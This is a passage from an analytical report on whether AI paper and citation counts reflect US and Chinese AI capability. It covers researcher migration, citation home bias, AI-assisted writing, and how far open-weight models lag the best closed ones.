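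All of these studies cover only PhD graduates, and graduates with lower degrees leave much more often. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, estimates that three-quarters of international PhD graduates stay long-term, but only half of those with master's degrees and fewer than a fifth of those with bachelor's degrees do. CSET's 2019 report estimated that 44,000 international students a year graduate with master's degrees in AI-related fields, and 3,000 with PhDs. CSET's stay rates therefore leave out most foreign AI graduates, though these graduates presumably write far fewer papers than the PhDs do.

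### Fewer arrivals, few departures

CSET's data end before the pandemic and before much of the recent tension between the two countries. Sheehan and Zhuang later followed up on the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Those who stayed were split almost evenly between companies and professorships. The 10 who went to China included Yang, another startup founder and five professors at leading universities.

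In the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year, which implies that about half of the total drop came in that year. The report's mobility data measure net flow, or arrivals minus departures, which peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89 percent is also a net figure, some of the drop could come from more people leaving.

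A country can retain most of its foreign researchers even when arrivals fall steeply. Suppose it has 1,000 foreign researchers and loses 2.3 percent of them a year, the rate that would leave 87 out of 100 after six years. With 100 arrivals a year, the group grows by 77 in the first year. If arrivals fall by 89 percent, to 11, it shrinks by 12. In both cases, about 870 of the original 1,000 would remain after six years.

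The United States also has far more AI researchers than it gains each year through migration. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the country. The net flow figures are 12-month averages, and if they describe monthly moves, the 2025 level adds only about 300 people a year. Losing new arrivals would take years to noticeably affect the size of the workforce, and probably longer to affect its papers.

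Stanford HAI's data come from the company Zeki, which tracks AI talent outside China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the United States and China and can't support a comparison of the two countries' workforces. Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

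All 100 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample were already in the United States in 2019 and had a paper accepted at a very selective conference. The sample therefore excludes anyone who had returned to China before then or who arrived later. Most of the 100 now have established careers in America, while a student who finishes a PhD in 2026 faces different visa rules and has better job offers from China. Shvadron and colleagues don't cover recent graduates either, since the last ones they follow finished in 2019. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes Chinese companies recruiting at NeurIPS 2025 and quotes a doctoral student at the University of Texas who guessed that 70 percent of the AI researchers around them stay and 30 percent return to China. One student's guess is weak evidence, but if accurate, a 70 percent stay rate would be a clear drop from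 the 91 percent in CSET's data.

There is better evidence that more Chinese researchers never leave China. Chinese institutions employed 28 percent of the sampled authors at NeurIPS 2022, up from 11 percent in 2019, while American institutions' share fell from 59 to 42 percent. Researchers of Chinese origin made up nearly half of the 2022 sample. If almost everyone at the Chinese institutions was of Chinese origin, more than half of the researchers of Chinese origin worked in China in 2022, up from 37 percent in 2019. According to an Economist analysis described in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China.

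Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution found a similar pattern at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), they traced the 356 researchers who wrote its seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and most of those are now in China. A sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will contain many returnees, so it can't show how common returning is. The 145 with only Chinese affiliations are more informative, because American stay rates don't include them and their papers have counted as Chinese from the start.

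## How much do publication counts say about AI capability?

In a 2020 brief, Murdick and colleagues, including Dunham, called a country's output of top research a "simple, imperfect approximation" of national competition, and CSET has not presented its paper counts as a measure of which country builds better AI. They reasoned that a paper matters if it changes the direction of later research, and that citations from other AI researchers are a rough sign that it did. In that sense, a country with a large share of the most-cited papers is more of a leader. They warned that researchers cite papers for complex reasons, and they used the comparison mainly to show how much the definition of AI affects the result.

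In 2023 CSET wrote more bluntly that research output alone does not indicate technology leadership. It is only one input to innovation, and companies and militaries often don't publish their research. CSET therefore also considers patents, investment, companies' capabilities and market shares, and governance.

Patent data are also inconclusive. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, China accounted for 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12 percent. But among AI patents granted since 2010, American patents received 52 percent of the citations from later patents and Chinese patents received 30 percent.

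### What companies keep to themselves

Companies now build most notable AI models. Stanford HAI takes its figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts a model as "notable" if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is highly cited. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI could sort by type of developer, companies alone made 87 and universities alone made one. Developers released 80 of 95 models without the training code. A company can publish a paper about a model and still leave out whatever made it better than its rivals.

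This secrecy probably hides more American work than Chinese. Companies contributed about a quarter of American AI papers in 2024 and 18 percent of Chinese ones. The number of company papers among each year's 100 most-cited fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. If all 11 of the lost papers were American, they would explain more than half of the American decline in the top 100, from 64 papers to 46. The data don't show whether they were, and they exclude papers that companies wrote jointly with universities.

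Another limitation is that rivals can use published work too. In the CSET brief *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) argued that the field was so open that advances in algorithms were unlikely to give either country a lasting advantage. A paper is therefore good evidence that a country has people who can do the research, but weak evidence that it has something other countries lack.

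### Citations from home

Chinese papers get many of their citations from other Chinese papers. Some of this is expected, because a country with many researchers has many people who might cite its work. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, tried to separate this effect of size from any preference researchers have for citing work from their own country. Their sample was 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals. The journals cover 20 fields of science, engineering and medicine, including computer science, but the sample leaves out the conferences where much AI research appears.

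Qiu and colleagues define home bias as the difference between China's share of the citations to Chinese articles and its share of the world's papers. If nationality had no effect on citations, the two shares would be equal.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that came from the same country | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Expected from the country's share of papers | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias, in percentage points | 42.3 | 15.9 |

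They then reduced each country's home citations to the expected number, which removed 42 percent of China's total citations and 16 percent of America's. China dropped from second in the world to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

The same correction would put the US ahead of China in AI citations. Applied to ETO's totals for 2019 to 2024, it would cut China's citations from 10.3 million to about 5.9 million and America's from 8.9 million to 7.5 million. This is only an illustration, because the size of each cut was calculated across 20 fields combined. But China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of those fields, including computer science. Highly cited Chinese AI papers from the 2010s also got about 65 percent of their citations from China, which now produces about 25 percent of all AI papers, so a home bias of around 40 percentage points is plausible for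 those papers.

Whether analysts should make the correction depends on why researchers cite work from their own country. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on related topics. This suggests that some home citations are favors or formalities. Qiu and colleagues also mention an earlier speculation that Chinese researchers cite senior colleagues who influence their funding and promotion.

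Fast growth could also make the bias look larger than it is. Citations come from later papers, and China's share of the world's papers was much higher at the end of the period than its 15 percent average. Qiu and colleagues say their benchmark allows for the growth of Chinese science, and they still found a large bias after controlling for field and period. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) examines how much of China's home citation rate reflects preference and how much follows automatically from rising output. It describes a shrinking bias, whereas Qiu and colleagues found a growing one.

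Foreign researchers may also overlook good Chinese work. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022) examined citations in papers from the NeurIPS conference. Chinese papers made up 34 percent of the set but received 9 percent of American citations. American institutions cited them less often than European papers, although there were six times as many Chinese papers. Part of this gap arises because the cited works include older papers from outside NeurIPS, which are less likely to be Chinese. At this conference, Americans also cited their own country's work more than Chinese researchers cited theirs (41 percent of citations versus 21 percent).

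Chemistry shows a similar pattern. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) reported in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* that, in raw data, Chinese articles received half as many American citations as articles from other countries. If part of that gap exists because American researchers overlook Chinese work, discounting citations from within China undervalues that work even more.

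Even half of this correction would erase China's lead of about 16 percent in total AI citations. Its lead in the top-cited tenth of papers is wider, at 38 percent, and foreign citations to highly cited Chinese AI papers were rising in CSET's data. None of these studies recalculates the top tenth without the excess home citations, so it is unclear how much of the 38 percent lead would remain.

### Rewards for publishing and help from AI

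Imbrie and colleagues warned that paper and patent counts could be "limited or even misleading", and that financial incentives for publishing could distort them. They did not estimate the size of the effect. A bonus for each paper encourages researchers to split one result into several papers or to submit work they would otherwise have dropped. Rewards tied to citations can distort citation counts as well. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* gives the example of Italy, where policies based on citation counts led to an abnormal rise in home bias.

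In early 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers, but Chinese AI output still more than doubled between 2019 and 2024. Bonuses were probably not the main cause of the growth, although universities may have ignored the instruction or kept rewarding papers through promotions. The average Chinese AI paper also doesn't seem to be low-quality. About 13 percent of Chinese papers are in the most-cited tenth, compared with a world average of 10 percent, though home bias in citations may account for some of the difference.

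AI tools now make papers easier to write in every country. In *MELD*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text on 5.7 million sections from 1.3 million arXiv papers. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of sections from 2016 to 2022, when people wrote nearly all of them without such tools. It flagged 4.1 percent of sections from 2023 and 25.4 percent of those from January to July 2026.

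The 25.4 percent figure is the share of sections flagged, not the share of papers written by a machine. For most flagged sections, the detector rated AI polishing or paraphrasing of existing text as the most likely explanation. It classified fewer than 2 percent of them as generated from scratch. Li and colleagues also found that, among papers from major conferences, those whose abstracts had the highest detector scores got lower ratings from reviewers. Some of the additional papers may therefore be weaker.

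Researchers who use AI tools seem to publish more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compares authors' output before and after signs of AI use appear in their writing. Adoption was associated with a 36 percent increase in papers on arXiv, and a 43 percent increase among authors with Asian names, who may gain more from help with English. But researchers may start using the tools when they have more to write up, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

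The difference between these numbers is too small to explain China's lead. If every researcher in China published 43 percent more and every researcher in the United States 36 percent more, China's output relative to America's would rise by only 5 percent, but China has 76 percent more AI papers. This calculation is rough, since many authors with Asian names work in the United States. The timing is clearer evidence, because years before ChatGPT's release China had already passed the United States in number of papers and, according to three of CSET's studies, caught up in highly cited ones.

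### Comparing papers with models

Paper counts are not a reliable guide to capability, because China now leads in them but does not have the best models, although it is close. Stanford HAI's chapter counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Its web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35, without explaining the difference. The chapter uses a copy of Epoch AI's list from February 12, 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years, so the web page probably uses a later copy. Either way, the American lead is about 1.7 to 1.

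Other regions show a much larger mismatch between paper counts and notable models. By Stanford HAI's count, Europe and India each published more AI papers than the United States in 2024, though 39 percent of the papers have no country listed. All of Europe produced two notable models in 2025, fewer than South Korea's five.

The model counts also have weaknesses. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand and may miss some that got little attention in English. Their criteria include high citation counts, so the list isn't fully independent of the papers. A minor release also counts as much as a company's best system.

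Test scores avoid the last problem. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. For each open model, Raschka found the first closed model to reach its score on an index of many tests and counted the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
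|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on December 3, 2026, 93 days behind the best closed models, which are American. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads the US by about three months in open models but trails the best closed models by about the same amount.

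Part of Kimi's lag comes from Moonshot's delay in releasing the weights. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service on October 23, 12 days before the weights could be downloaded. Kimi was 52 days behind when counted from October 23. On a related index from the same testing company, it scored 55 at launch, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

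Epoch AI finds a longer gap, with the best open models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index since January 2026. All of these comparisons are between open and closed models, which only approximates comparing China with the United States. A better closed model from a Chinese company would narrow the gap. Companies in both countries may also have unreleased models, which could change the gap in either direction.

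### Were the papers an early sign?

Defenders of paper counts can answer that the counts measure how many trained researchers a country has, and that strong models come later. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarizes a version of this argument by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science. Hook estimates that China has 30,000 active AI researchers and counts 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. In Western countries, the work is concentrated in a few hubs. Hook treats DeepSeek's success as a sign of China's growing capabilities. Digital Science sells the database behind these figures, so it has an interest in their usefulness.

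The argument has a plausible mechanism, since companies that build models need people who can do research, and universities train those people partly by having them write papers. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. The timing also fits, since China caught up in highly cited papers between 2016 and 2019 by CSET's later counts, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

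But this is one sequence of events in two countries, and other explanations fit it equally well. Government money could have produced both the papers and the models. In 2020 Imbrie and colleagues described billions in Chinese state funding for AI, which was also drawing in private investment. China would then have gained in both research output and AI capability even if its papers did nothing to improve its models. Chinese companies could also have learned much of what they needed from American papers.

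Computing power could explain why the United States is still ahead in AI models. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. It also finds that American models use more computing power in training than Chinese ones, though American companies no longer report the figures and recent values are estimates. China's papers may be an accurate guide to its researchers' ability if a shortage of chips is holding the country back, but they probably overstate that ability if chips matter less. The gap in models is consistent with both possibilities.

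Separating these explanations would require data from many countries on papers, computing power and investment, all measured before the models appeared. Europe's record suggests that publishing many papers is not enough to produce leading models, but it can't show whether China would have come this close without publishing so many.
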